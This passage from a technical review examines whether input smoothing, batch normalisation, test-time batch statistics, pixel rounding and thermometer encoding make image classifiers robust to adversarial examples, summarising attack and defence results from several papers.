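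Raju and Lipasti concluded that blurring the first layer's feature maps works better than blurring the image, but the reason is less clear. If the layer only computed weighted sums at every pixel, blurring before or after it would give the same result except at the borders. The difference must therefore come from the layer's non-linear function or from the maps having a coarser grid than the image, so that a 5 by 5 window covers more of the image.

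Next, they trained networks to do the smoothing themselves. Some had an extra filter layer, and training pushed its weights towards similar values. Others instead had a penalty in the training loss that discouraged rough feature maps. One such penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring values. Another measures how far each value is from the local average.

Raju and Lipasti attacked these networks directly and then adapted the attack. Against the filter layers, they restricted the stickers to low frequencies. Against the penalties, they added the same penalty to the attacker's loss, which also pushed the attack toward smooth feature maps. The success rates below are for the easiest wrong class to reach.

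| Network | Clean accuracy | Direct attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91% | 90% | – |
| 3 by 3 filter layer | 86.3% | 55% | 52.5% |
| 5 by 5 filter layer | 86.3% | 47.5% | 75% |
| 7 by 7 filter layer | 87% | 30% | 20% |
| Total variation penalty | 85.6% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Local average penalty | 84.5% | 10% | 47.5% |

The local average penalty looked best until the attack accounted for it. The adapted attack was weaker than the direct one on two of the filter layers, so it was not always a good adaptation. With a stricter limit on frequency, its success rate against the 7 by 7 filter rose from 20% to 35%. The total variation penalty resisted attack best, although a better attack might reduce its advantage.

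Raju and Lipasti also tested all the filter layers and penalties against ten steps of PGD with ε = 8/255, which could change any part of the picture, and the attack succeeded every time. They had expected this, because their defences assume that the perturbation, like a sticker, covers only a small area and stands out from its surroundings.

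## Does batch normalisation help or harm?

A smoothing filter lets neighbouring pixels affect one another, and batch normalisation can let whole pictures affect one another. Whether it does depends on where its mean μ and standard deviation σ come from. The name covers three different operations:

- Input normalisation with fixed statistics uses a μ and σ that the defender computed once, from the training pictures.
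- Input normalisation with batch statistics computes μ and σ afresh from each batch of test pictures.
- Learned batch normalisation layers sit inside the network. Each one normalises the values in a layer, multiplies them by a learned number γ and adds another, β. At test time they normally use averages of μ and σ stored during training.

Rakin and colleagues normalised the input using batch statistics, and this step produced their 98.05% on MNIST without adversarial training. Most later research concerns learned layers, so it applies only indirectly to their result.

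### Fixed statistics only change the scale

Batch normalisation with fixed statistics multiplies the perturbation and the image's contrast by the same factor, 1/σ. If σ is 0.34, a perturbation of 0.3 grows to 0.89 and the distance between black and white grows from 1 to 2.97, so the perturbation is still 30% of the range.

Batch normalisation with fixed statistics may make a network easier to train, but it adds no robustness by itself. As with tanh, a classifier can undo it, and the gradient signs that FGSM and PGD follow stay the same.

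### Batch statistics can undo an attack

Batch statistics change when the attacker changes the pictures. Suppose every picture in a batch is a simplified digit in which 13% of the pixels are white stroke (1) and 87% are black background (0). The pixel values have a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of √(0.13 × 0.87) = 0.336. Suppose also that the attacker alters every picture in the same way, with ε = 0.3.

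An even attack raises the whole background to 0.3 and lowers the whole stroke to 0.7. A patterned attack also lowers the stroke to 0.7 but raises only half the background.

| Pictures | Statistics | Background | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | −0.39 | 2.59 |
| Even attack | Clean | 0.51 | 1.69 |
| Even attack | Attacked batch | −0.39 | 2.59 |
| Patterned attack | Clean | −0.39 and 0.51 | 1.69 |
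| Patterned attack | Attacked batch | −0.96 and 0.34 | 2.06 |

Normalising with batch statistics undoes the even attack. The attack reduces the contrast to 40% of its original value, but it reduces the standard deviation by the same proportion, so dividing by the standard deviation restores the contrast and gives the classifier exactly the values it would have received from clean digits.

The patterned attack does better. It opens a gap of 0.3 between the two halves of the background. Batch normalisation divides this gap by the attacked batch's standard deviation of 0.232, which widens it to 1.29, compared with 0.89 under clean statistics. The pattern is larger only in absolute terms, not relative to the digit, because batch normalisation stretches the stroke as well.

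This arithmetic may explain the strong MNIST figures, though this is an inference, not a finding of the 2018 study. An attack that treats μ and σ as constants tends to brighten the background and darken the stroke, and batch normalisation then cancels much of that change. The same mechanism could help explain the high accuracy at ε = 0.5, which cannot be robust accuracy. A digit with its background at 0.49 and its stroke at 0.51 is almost invisible, but normalising with batch statistics restores it in full, and only an exactly uniform grey would erase it.

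The explanation holds only if LS-PGA changed the original pixels. If it changed the normalised values, the smaller real budget is more likely the cause. Neither explanation implies that the system would resist an attacker who kept to the stated budget and accounted for the batch statistics.

The correction also helps little on photographs. At ε = 8/255, an attacker can change each pixel by only 3% of the range, which barely reduces the contrast of most pictures and so leaves little to restore. That fits the results on CIFAR-10, where batch normalisation lowered accuracy under attack.

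### The answer depends on the other pictures

The worked example assumed that the attacker altered the whole batch. If only one of 100 digits is altered by the even attack, the batch statistics barely change. The attacked digit's background comes out at 0.50 and its stroke at 1.69, almost the same as with clean statistics. Attacking every picture in a test batch can therefore overstate the defence's benefit, because a single attacked picture among clean ones would not receive the same correction.

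The label a model gives a picture can depend on the rest of the batch, so robust accuracy is well defined only when we specify what else is in the batch and who controls it.

An attacker can also leave the target picture unchanged and alter other pictures in its batch. If ten all-white pictures replace ten of the 100 simplified digits, the normalised value of the stroke pixels in the remaining digits drops from 2.59 to 1.90. Whether this would change any labels depends on the classifier.

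Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, turned this idea into an attack on networks whose learned layers use the statistics of the test batch. Engineers sometimes run networks this way because it improves accuracy on pictures that differ from the training data, such as photographs taken in fog. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a target picture in the batch and a wrong label for it.
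2. The attacker adds a few pictures to the batch and runs the network on all of them together.
3. The attacker computes how the target's loss depends on the pixels of the added pictures. The two are connected only through the shared means and standard deviations.
4. The attacker adjusts the added pictures by PGD, leaves the target unchanged, and repeats.

In batches of 200 pictures, the target received the attacker's chosen label at these rates:

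| Share of the batch that the attacker controls | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | – | – | 80.80% |
| 5% | 25.87% | 46.80% | 99.47% |
| 10% | 55.47% | 93.73% | 100% |
| 20% | 92.80% | 100% | – |

The images in all three datasets had added noise, blur or similar damage. The attacker could also aim to raise the overall error rate. By controlling 10% of an ImageNet batch, the attacker raised it from 47.79% to 79.03% on everyone else's images.

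These conditions strongly favoured the attacker, who knew the network's weights, could read all the other pictures in the batch, and could give the added pictures any valid pixel values. When changes to the added pictures were limited to 8/255, success on ImageNet came close to 100% only if the attacker controlled 32 of the 200 pictures.

Wu and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points with eight malicious pictures, but attacks with 32 still succeeded more than 70% of the time. They also replaced the batch statistics with a mixture of 60% training statistics and 40% batch statistics. This cut the success rate against an adversarially trained network to about 20% with 20 malicious pictures.

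Normalising at the input gives an attacker much less control than normalising throughout a deep network. For greyscale pictures, an input stage has one mean and one standard deviation, so the other pictures in the batch can only change the target's overall brightness or contrast. A deep network has separate statistics for every channel of every normalised layer. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of the batch under the attacker's control, the attack's success rate was 79.07% on a network with 16 such layers and 92.80% on one with 28. The defender could remove the other pictures' influence by normalising each picture separately, which would still undo an attack that changes all pixels evenly.

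### Tests of batch statistics as a defence

The direct tests also use batch statistics inside the network, in learned layers. In *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses*, Goel (2020) compared two small networks on MNIST under FGSM with ε = 0.1, a third of the usual budget. The baseline classified 23% of the attacked digits correctly, compared with 69% for a new network that recomputed its normalisation statistics on test images.

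The new network also had batch normalisation after every convolutional or dense layer, which the baseline lacked. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of test-time statistics from those of the extra layers and the new training run. Goel considered 69% too low to be useful and did not test the network with PGD.

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, isolated the effect better by training a network once and then changing only the source of μ and σ. They reasoned that an attack shifts the values inside the network, so statistics stored from clean training images no longer match them.

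| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy, stored → batch statistics | Accuracy under PGD, stored → batch statistics |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 99.2% → 99.1% | 7.7% → 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02 | 92.1% → 87.2% | 23.1% → 46.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.02 | 68.9% → 58.7% | 7.3% → 18.5% |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.008 | 62.7% → 63.5% | 4.4% → 19.0% |

The gain was largest on MNIST but also appeared on photographs. It varied widely between networks. On CIFAR-10, batch statistics added 27 points for a 38-layer ResNet but only 4 for VGG-16, an older design without ResNet's shortcuts between layers.

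The attacker had altered the pictures that supplied the batch statistics, so these figures don't apply to a single attacked picture among clean ones. Their value also depends on whether the attacker's gradients accounted for the change in μ and σ, because an attack computed with stored statistics but tested with batch statistics targets a slightly different network. Awais and colleagues did not recommend batch statistics as a remedy, because reliable statistics need large batches that may not be available at test time.

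Research on related defences gives a reason for caution. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined systems that adjust to the test images before classifying them. One of these, DENT, updates γ and β in the learned normalisation layers to make the network's predictions more confident. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, an adversarially trained network was 58.0% accurate under AutoAttack without DENT and 78.8% accurate with it.

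Chen and colleagues then computed the perturbations on the network without DENT and submitted the perturbed images to the adapting system. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 64.4%, and a version of PGD designed to produce confident errors reduced it to 59.5%. Almost all of the 20.8-point gain had come from the difficulty of attacking a system that keeps changing. DENT adapts γ and β instead of μ and σ, so this doesn't prove that gains from batch statistics would vanish too.

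They also designed a stronger attack against systems that adapt to the test pictures. The attacker runs the defence on the attacked pictures to obtain the adapted network, then computes new perturbations that fool this network and all the earlier ones at once. Against another defence, which retrains the network on the stored examples nearest to each test picture, this attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 97.7% to 0.5%.

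One such defence succeeded by repeating adversarial training from scratch for each test set, with random choices made after the attacker had finished. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.12% under the strongest attack tried, compared with 45.29% for ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack. Retraining for every test set takes a great deal of compute.

### Learned layers make ordinary networks more vulnerable

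In a network trained in the ordinary way, batch normalisation usually raises clean accuracy slightly but lowers accuracy under attack by much more. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) compared networks with and without these layers. They used 20-step PGD as the attack, except on MNIST, where they used 100 steps of iterative FGSM.

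| Dataset and network | Approximate ε on the 0–1 scale | Clean, without → with | Attacked, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 0.03 | 97.95% → 97.88% | 66.7% → 22.9% |
| SVHN, VGG-8 | 0.015 | 92.6% → 94.5% | 27.1% → 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-8 | 0.0075 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.0075 | 94.6% → 95.9% | 20.3% → 14.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.0025 | 90.4% → 91.5% | 32.8% → 22.0% |

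In the ImageNet figures, a picture counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five guesses. The WideResNet "without" batch normalisation still had one batch normalisation layer.

The second column differs from the budgets in the paper because Galloway and colleagues applied ε to already normalised pixels. On CIFAR-10, the normalised values span about four units, so their ε of 0.03 is about a quarter of the usual budget. None of these networks is robust by the standards of adversarial training, but the ones with batch normalisation are more vulnerable than the ones without it.

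Over five training runs on SVHN, batch normalisation lowered accuracy under attack by 17 ± 1 percentage points, which is too large a drop to be chance variation between runs. It also made the SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks less accurate on images with random noise, which involves no gradients.

Gradient masking could still distort the comparison if the networks without batch normalisation had less useful gradients. Galloway and colleagues checked this by transferring adversarial examples between ImageNet networks. Plain networks were 10.5 to 16.4 percentage points more accurate on examples made with normalised networks than normalised networks were on examples made with plain ones. However, examples transferred better between networks of the same kind. On examples from a plain VGG-11, a normalised VGG-13 was 42.9% accurate and a plain one 37.8%. On examples from a normalised VGG-11, the plain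 VGG-13 was 58.2% accurate and the normalised one 45.0%. The transfer test supports their conclusion, but less strongly than the white-box figures do.

### Why the layers might do harm

Galloway and colleagues argue that batch normalisation discards information. It gives every unit the same mean and variance over each batch, so the network can no longer use differences in mean and variance between batches, and distances between images become distorted as layers are added.

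They also point to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Designers often reduce it when they add batch normalisation, because clean accuracy doesn't suffer. On MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, a plain network kept 87.9% accuracy under attack with weight decay and 53.2% without it. A network with batch normalisation kept 66.2% with weight decay and 8.6% without it. Weight decay therefore offset much of the harm from batch normalisation, but the batch-normalised network was still less accurate under attack than the plain one.

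Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) offer another explanation in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, based on the kinds of pattern a network learns. A robust feature still points to the right class after any permitted perturbation. A non-robust feature also helps classify clean pictures, but a small perturbation can make it useless or misleading. If batch normalisation helps a network learn more non-robust features, clean accuracy should rise while accuracy under attack falls.

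Their results follow that pattern. On CIFAR-10, batch normalisation raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 92.15% to 95.6% but lowered its accuracy under PGD from 49.33% to 36.37%, at a budget of only 1/255. They also measured how much a little added noise changes the direction of the loss gradient. The direction changed more in networks with batch normalisation, which they take as a sign of reliance on non-robust features. This evidence is indirect, since a gradient can change direction for other reasons.

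In their most informative comparison, Benz and colleagues tested batch, layer, instance and group normalisation on seven combinations of network and dataset. The last three methods take their statistics from one picture at a time. All four lowered accuracy under attack in every case. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, this time with a limit on the overall size of the perturbation, accuracy fell from 29.24% without normalisation to between 6.43% and 10.80% with it.

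Sharing statistics between pictures therefore can't be the whole cause of the vulnerability. Outdated training statistics, which Awais and colleagues blame, can't be the whole cause either, because methods that normalise each picture separately don't store statistics from training. Both may still make batch normalisation more harmful.

### Mixing clean and attacked pictures in training

Adversarial training changes the effect of batch normalisation because it makes the network rely less on non-robust features. Benz and colleagues found that batch normalisation had only a limited influence in this setting on CIFAR-10. Other researchers found a large effect on ImageNet when the training data contained both clean and adversarial images.

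Clean and attacked pictures produce different means and variances inside the network, but batch normalisation normally uses one set of stored statistics for both. Xie and Yuille, in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), proposed passing clean pictures through one set of normalisation layers during training and attacked pictures through another, while sharing the rest of the network. They found that a network trained this way can become strongly robust even when its training includes clean pictures.

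This creates a new difficulty at test time, when the system must choose a set of layers without knowing whether someone has altered the picture. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* that the clean set gives good clean accuracy but poor robustness, and the other set does the reverse. They removed the layers altogether and compared the result with ordinary batch normalisation on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50, equal weights for clean and attacked pictures in training, and ε = 8/255.

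| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| With batch normalisation | 59.28% | 13.57% |
| Without it | 74.06% | 23.56% |

Removing the layers improved both figures, by 14.8 and 10.0 points. But a deep ResNet is hard to train without normalisation, so Wang and colleagues used a redesigned version that normalises the weights of each layer instead of the values passing through it. Some of the gain may come from this redesign.

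They also tried instance normalisation, which does not share statistics between examples, but it helped only slightly. If mixed statistics were the only problem, it should have helped more.

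## Does quantising the pixels help?

Tanh can only shrink a small change to a pixel. Rounding can remove the change or enlarge it, depending on how close the pixel was to the boundary between two levels.

### A change vanishes or becomes a full step

The formula for rounding a pixel value x to one of k evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1 is

T(x) = ⌊(k − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With 15 levels, neighbouring levels are 1/14, or 0.071, apart, and a pixel value of 0.62 becomes 9/14, or 0.643.

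Suppose the attacker may change this pixel by ε = 8/255, or 0.031. Raising it to 0.651 has no effect, because it still rounds to 0.643. Lowering it to 0.589 takes it below the boundary at 0.607, so it rounds to 0.571. The classifier then receives a change of 0.071, more than twice the attacker's change.

Fifteen levels have 14 boundaries between them, and any pixel value within 8/255 of a boundary can cross it. If pixel values are evenly spread, 88% of them (14 × 16/255) are that close to a boundary.

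| Levels | Values that can cross a boundary | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 1 |
| 8 | 44% | 0.143 |
| 15 | 88% | 0.071 |
| 16 | 94% | 0.067 |
| 32 | 100% | 0.032 |

With fewer levels, fewer pixels cross a rounding boundary, but those that do move further, and the two effects cancel. An attacker usually wants to push a pixel in one direction, and with 15 levels about 44% of values can cross a boundary that way. Moving 44% of the pixels by 0.071 gives an average change of 0.031, which is ε again, and the average is the same for every row of the table. So if pixel values are evenly spread, rounding does not reduce the largest average shift in a weighted sum, on which the linearity argument was based.

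Rounding can help when pixel values are not evenly spread. With a single threshold at 0.5 and ε = 0.3, an attacker can flip only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, and most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) found that only about 47 of the 784 pixels in the median digit could change level. Even if all 47 flip, the total change is 47, compared with up to 784 × 0.3 ≈ 235 without rounding.

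### Thermometer encoding and LS-PGA

In a thermometer encoding with ten levels, digit k is 1 if the pixel value is greater than k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000 and 0.71 becomes 1111111000.

A perturbation smaller than one level can still change the code. Wiyatno and colleagues write that such perturbations have no effect, which is true of their example, where 0.72 and 0.75 get the same code. But 0.79 and 0.81 get different codes, although they are closer together.

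Buckman and colleagues intended thermometer encoding to make the network less linear. An ordinary first layer multiplies each pixel value by a weight, so its response grows in proportion to brightness. With thermometer encoding, each digit has its own weight, and a pixel with six ones contributes the sum of the first six weights. The layer can therefore learn a different response to each brightness level. It could do this even with 256 levels, where rounding discards nothing.

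They also tried one-hot encoding, in which a single 1 marks the level. It loses the order of the levels, since the codes for 0.66 and 0.71 differ as much as those for 0.66 and 0.05. Thermometer encoding did better in most of their tests.

Like any rounding, the encoding gives plain PGD no useful gradient. Buckman and colleagues designed LS-PGA to get around this:

1. For each pixel, the attacker gives a score to every level within the budget.
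2. The attacker converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and blends the codes of those levels in these proportions.
3. The attacker feeds the blend to the classifier, computes how the loss depends on each score, and adjusts the scores to raise the loss.
4. After the last step, the attacker replaces each blend with the nearest real code.

For example, with ε = 0.05, the code for a pixel of 0.66 can have six or seven ones. Blending 70% of the first code with 30% of the second gives six ones, then 0.3, then three zeros. Blending makes the loss change smoothly with the scores, but the classifier never receives a digit of 0.3 in normal use, so its gradient there may be a poor guide to its response to real codes.

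The workshop version of the thermometer paper lists 40 LS-PGA steps for MNIST, compared with the seven that Rakin and colleagues used, and reports that running more than 40 made no difference. A longer run therefore wouldn't have exposed the problem if the gradients were misleading.

### BPDA against thermometer encoding

Athalye and colleagues attacked thermometer encoding on CIFAR-10 with BPDA. On the backward pass, they replaced the kth digit with the ramp min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), where l is the number of levels. The ramp is zero below the digit's threshold, k/l, and rises linearly above it.

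| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | LS-PGA | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, ordinary training | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Without adversarial training, BPDA had already reduced accuracy to 1% at half this budget. The encoding had provided no measurable robustness, and accuracy had stayed at 50% under LS-PGA only because that attack was weak. *DeepRobust* (2020), which describes a software library of attacks and defences, accordingly lists thermometer encoding under gradient masking.

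The original tests had already shown a warning sign. Adversarial examples made on a different, adversarially trained network reduced the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% it kept under the white-box attack.

The 30% is harder to explain, because adversarial training without thermometer encoding does better, at 47% in Athalye and colleagues' results table and 50% in a graph caption. They attribute the lower figure to the attack used in training. The thermometer network was trained on examples from seven steps of LS-PGA, which taught it to resist those examples but not the worse ones that LS-PGA missed.

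The comparison changes both the encoding and the training attack, so the encoding itself may have done harm. Results from Chen and colleagues make that less likely. They retrained an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on images rounded to 16 levels, without thermometer encoding. Its accuracy was 47.18% under BPDA, compared with 45.50% for the original network under PGD.

These figures also affect how Rakin and colleagues' results should be interpreted. Their tanh system gained about three points on CIFAR-10 over thermometer encoding alone, but they measured both systems with the attack that overstated the robustness of thermometer encoding by 50 points.

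### Plain rounding on five datasets

Chen and colleagues tested rounding without the encoding. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs). They attacked the rounded systems with BPDA, replacing the rounding with a smooth curve through the levels on the backward pass.

The next two tables give clean accuracy followed by attacked accuracy, in percent, for networks that had not been retrained on rounded pictures.

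| Levels, ordinary network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 99.17 / 0 | 91.18 / 0 | 95.01 / 4.20 | 97.35 / 7.83 | 94.50 / 27.50 |
| 32 | – | – | 94.40 / 4.51 | 97.34 / 9.93 | 94.40 / 27.30 |
| 16 | – | – | 92.71 / 6.72 | 97.15 / 13.88 | 92.80 / 30.60 |
| 8 | – | – | 83.66 / 9.12 | 95.06 / 18.28 | 88.10 / 30.80 |
| 2 | 98.76 / 75.39 | 77.18 / 38.07 | 38.30 / 18.05 | 61.91 / 32.12 | 50.80 / 24.40 |

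| Levels, adversarially trained network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 98.40 / 92.72 | 86.26 / 71.53 | 87.25 / 45.50 | 94.11 / 74.34 | 96.40 / 5.20 |
| 32 | – | – | 87.20 / 47.20 | 94.02 / 75.45 | 96.40 / 8.40 |
| 16 | – | – | 87.09 / 47.11 | 93.85 / 75.66 | 96.10 / 11.80 |
| 8 | – | – | 86.51 / 46.80 | 93.08 / 74.46 | 94.00 / 12.90 |
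| 2 | 98.18 / 97.32 | 82.68 / 66.52 | 74.59 / 34.30 | 68.43 / 55.55 | 56.20 / 11.90 |

Both tables use budgets of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for GTSRB. For CIFAR-10, the budget is 2/255 for the ordinary network and 8/255 for the adversarially trained one. For ImageNet, the corresponding budgets are 1/255 and 4/255. The attack on the ordinary ImageNet network took only one step, so that network's figures are especially weak upper bounds.

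MNIST is the only dataset on which rounding greatly raises accuracy under attack while barely lowering clean accuracy. Fashion-MNIST has the same format, but rounding to two levels lowers the ordinary network's clean accuracy by 14 points and makes the adversarially trained one easier to attack. On photographs, rounding with enough levels to keep clean accuracy high raises the ordinary network's accuracy under attack by only a few points.

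Some of the small gains on adversarially trained networks may not be real. Chen and colleagues used PGD to attack the networks without rounding and BPDA to attack those with it, mostly for the same number of steps, although BPDA usually needs more steps. A gain of one or two points on CIFAR-10 could reflect a slightly weaker attack.

Retraining on rounded pictures helped ordinary networks more. On CIFAR-10 with two levels, it raised clean accuracy to 80.38% and attacked accuracy to 46.44%. But the attack budget was a quarter of the usual one, so an attacker could flip only about 48 of a picture's 3,072 values if the values were evenly spread. These few full-range changes still fooled the network on more than a third of the pictures it had classified correctly.

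On MNIST, retraining the adversarially trained network lowered its attacked accuracy from 97.32% to 92.89%, about what it scores without rounding.

### Choosing the levels to suit the data

Evenly spaced levels don't depend on which pixel values occur in the pictures. Suppose each picture is a single pixel, with values near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. A threshold at 0.5 turns both classes white. Chen and colleagues therefore tried to use the training pictures to choose better levels, or codes. For colour pictures, each code is a whole colour.

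One method picks the most frequent pixel value as a code, discards all pixels within a set distance of it, and repeats. The other, k-medoids, looks for the k pixels that minimise the total distance from every pixel to its nearest code. The table compares accuracy under attack without rounding and with k-medoids codes, again without retraining.

| Dataset | Codes | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
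|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 0% → 75.43% | 92.72% → 97.20% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 0% → 48.44% | 71.53% → 73.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 4.20% → 8.56% | 45.50% → 46.68% |
| GTSRB | 300 | 7.83% → 14.61% | 74.34% → 75.56% |
| ImageNet | 300 | 27.50% → 33.80% | 5.20% → 12.20% |

Better codes made a clear difference only on Fashion-MNIST, where the ordinary network scored 38.07% with even spacing. The frequency method did no better than even spacing there, and the two gave similar results on the other datasets.

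The adaptive attack that Gu and colleagues ran against reduced colour depth in 2026 points the same way for evenly spaced levels on photographs.

### When rounding provably works

Chen and colleagues proved that rounding removes a perturbation completely if the pixel values form well-separated clusters. If the true codes are at least Γ apart and every natural pixel lies within Γ/8 of one of them, the proof holds for attack budgets up to nearly 5Γ/16. With black at 0 and white at 1, Γ is 1 and the limit is 0.31, just above the usual MNIST budget. The attacker could raise a dark pixel from 0.125 to 0.43, but it would still round to black.

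Real digits only partly meet this condition, because the edges of the strokes contain grey pixels. Chen and colleagues therefore also devised a way to check each picture separately. Rounding makes this possible because it leaves only a finite number of pictures that the classifier can receive:

1. For each pixel, list the codes that it could round to after any permitted change.
2. Form every combination of these codes across the whole picture.
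3. Run the classifier on each combination. If it is always right, no attack within the budget can succeed on that picture.

With two codes, a digit with 20 undecided pixels has 2²⁰ (about a million) versions. Chen and colleagues ran the check on all 10,000 MNIST test digits, but gave up on any digit whose number of versions exceeded a limit, which ranged from 2²⁵ to 2³⁰ depending on the budget.

| Budget ε | Proved robust | At least one version misclassified | Too many versions to check |
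|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.25 | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

The 96.43% is strong evidence of robustness at ε = 0.1. It is a proven lower bound, so no future attack can reduce it, whereas a stronger attack could reduce attacked accuracy. It is also higher than the best earlier proven bound for MNIST, 94.18%, which came from a more complicated method.

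At ε = 0.3 the proof covers only 4.31% of digits, mainly because the computation became too large. The best attack on this defence with an adversarially trained network left 97.24% accuracy, so the true accuracy under attack could lie anywhere between those figures. It may be fairly high, since Carlini's attack on Sabre succeeded on only 21% of MNIST digits when pixels were rounded to 0 or 1.

### Why CIFAR-10 does not meet the condition

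The pixels in CIFAR-10 do not form separate clusters. The training pictures contain about four million distinct colours, with the densest region along the line from black through grey to white. Chen and colleagues counted 1,567,080 pixels within 8/255 of the most crowded colour. A boundary drawn through such a region has many pixels close to it on both sides.

Using fewer codes moves them further apart but makes the picture harder to recognise. The following results are for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with codes chosen by frequency.

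| Codes | Clean, not retrained | Attacked, not retrained | Clean, retrained | Attacked, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.20% | 15.90% | 68.50% | 46.70% |
| 10 | 42.70% | 16.40% | 81.60% | 43.40% |
| 100 | 86.30% | 7.60% | 92.80% | 23.90% |
| 300 | 91.30% | 7.60% | 94.40% | 20.50% |

With 300 codes, the attacker can turn the median CIFAR-10 picture into about 300²⁷⁶ different rounded pictures, a number with 684 digits. For the median MNIST picture, the number is about 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion. An ordinary network's answer changes within a very short distance of most pictures, so Chen and colleagues argue that with so many versions, at least one will almost certainly be mislabelled. The argument is probabilistic, not a proof, but it fits their experiments. It also applies to thermometer encoding, which rounds pixels in much the same way.

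Adversarial training on the rounded pictures did not solve the problem. With 50 codes, the network withstood the attack on nearly 100% of its CIFAR-10 training pictures but on fewer than 50% of the test pictures. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network learned the right labels for rounded versions of the training pictures, which may be quite different from the versions an attacker can make from new pictures.

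### Rounding inside the network

Engineers often also round the outputs of a network's internal units, called activations, to save memory and computation. With 2 bits, the tanh-based defence in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* rounds each activation to −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1. Rakin, Yi and colleagues also tried letting the network learn the thresholds between these levels during adversarial training.

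| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 87.59% | 48.70% |
| 1 bit, fixed thresholds | 81.43% | 72.4% |
| 3 bits, fixed thresholds | 84.14% | 63.23% |
| 2 bits, learned thresholds | 85.76% | 79.83% |

The re-test in *Defensive Quantization* found gradient masking in the fixed-threshold version but did not cover learned thresholds, so it leaves their 79.83% untested.

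*Defensive Quantization* also explains how rounding activations can make an ordinary network easier to attack. Lin, Gan and Han altered 128 CIFAR-10 images and rounded the activations after the first layer to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the relative difference between the clean and attacked activations for perturbations up to about 3/255, but increased it for larger ones because more activations were rounded to a different level. Later layers can enlarge the error. If each layer multiplies it by 1.2, ten layers multiply it by more than six, so even a small perturbation may grow enough to change how activations are rounded deeper in the network.

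Their remedy was a training penalty that discourages each layer from enlarging differences. The table shows clean and attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM with ε = 8/255.

| Precision of activations | Plain rounding, clean / attacked | With penalty, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.8% / 39.3% | 95.9% / 49.1% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% / 30.2% | 95.8% / 51.8% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% / 19.0% | 95.8% / 49.8% |
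| 3 bits | 92.8% / 14.1% | 95.6% / 51.3% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% / 9.0% | 95.8% / 51.3% |

Five-bit rounding has almost no effect on clean accuracy but lowers accuracy under attack by nine points. With the penalty, rounding helps slightly, although most of the improvement comes from the penalty. The defence also looks stronger under FGSM than under PGD. Under PGD at the same budget, a network with the penalty and 1-bit rounding kept only 4% accuracy, compared with 1% for an ordinary network. Combined with adversarial training on PGD examples, the method raised accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50%.

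Rounding a network's weights causes a related problem. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks are vulnerable to the rounding errors. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) describes how these errors can grow from layer to layer until the network misclassifies a picture. An engineer who compresses an adversarially trained network therefore needs to retest its robustness.

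## What happens when several stages are combined?

Rounding removes changes that don't reach the next level, and a smoothing filter removes fine patterns. When the two are combined, an attacker still needs only one perturbation that passes both.

When a 3 by 3 mean filter is followed by rounding to 15 levels, the filter shrinks a checkerboard perturbation of amplitude ε = 8/255 to a ninth of that amplitude. Only about 5% of evenly spread pixel values then cross a rounding boundary in the direction the attacker wants. A broad brightening of the same amplitude passes through the filter at full strength, and 44% of the values cross, as many as with rounding alone. A white-box attacker will therefore choose the brightening.

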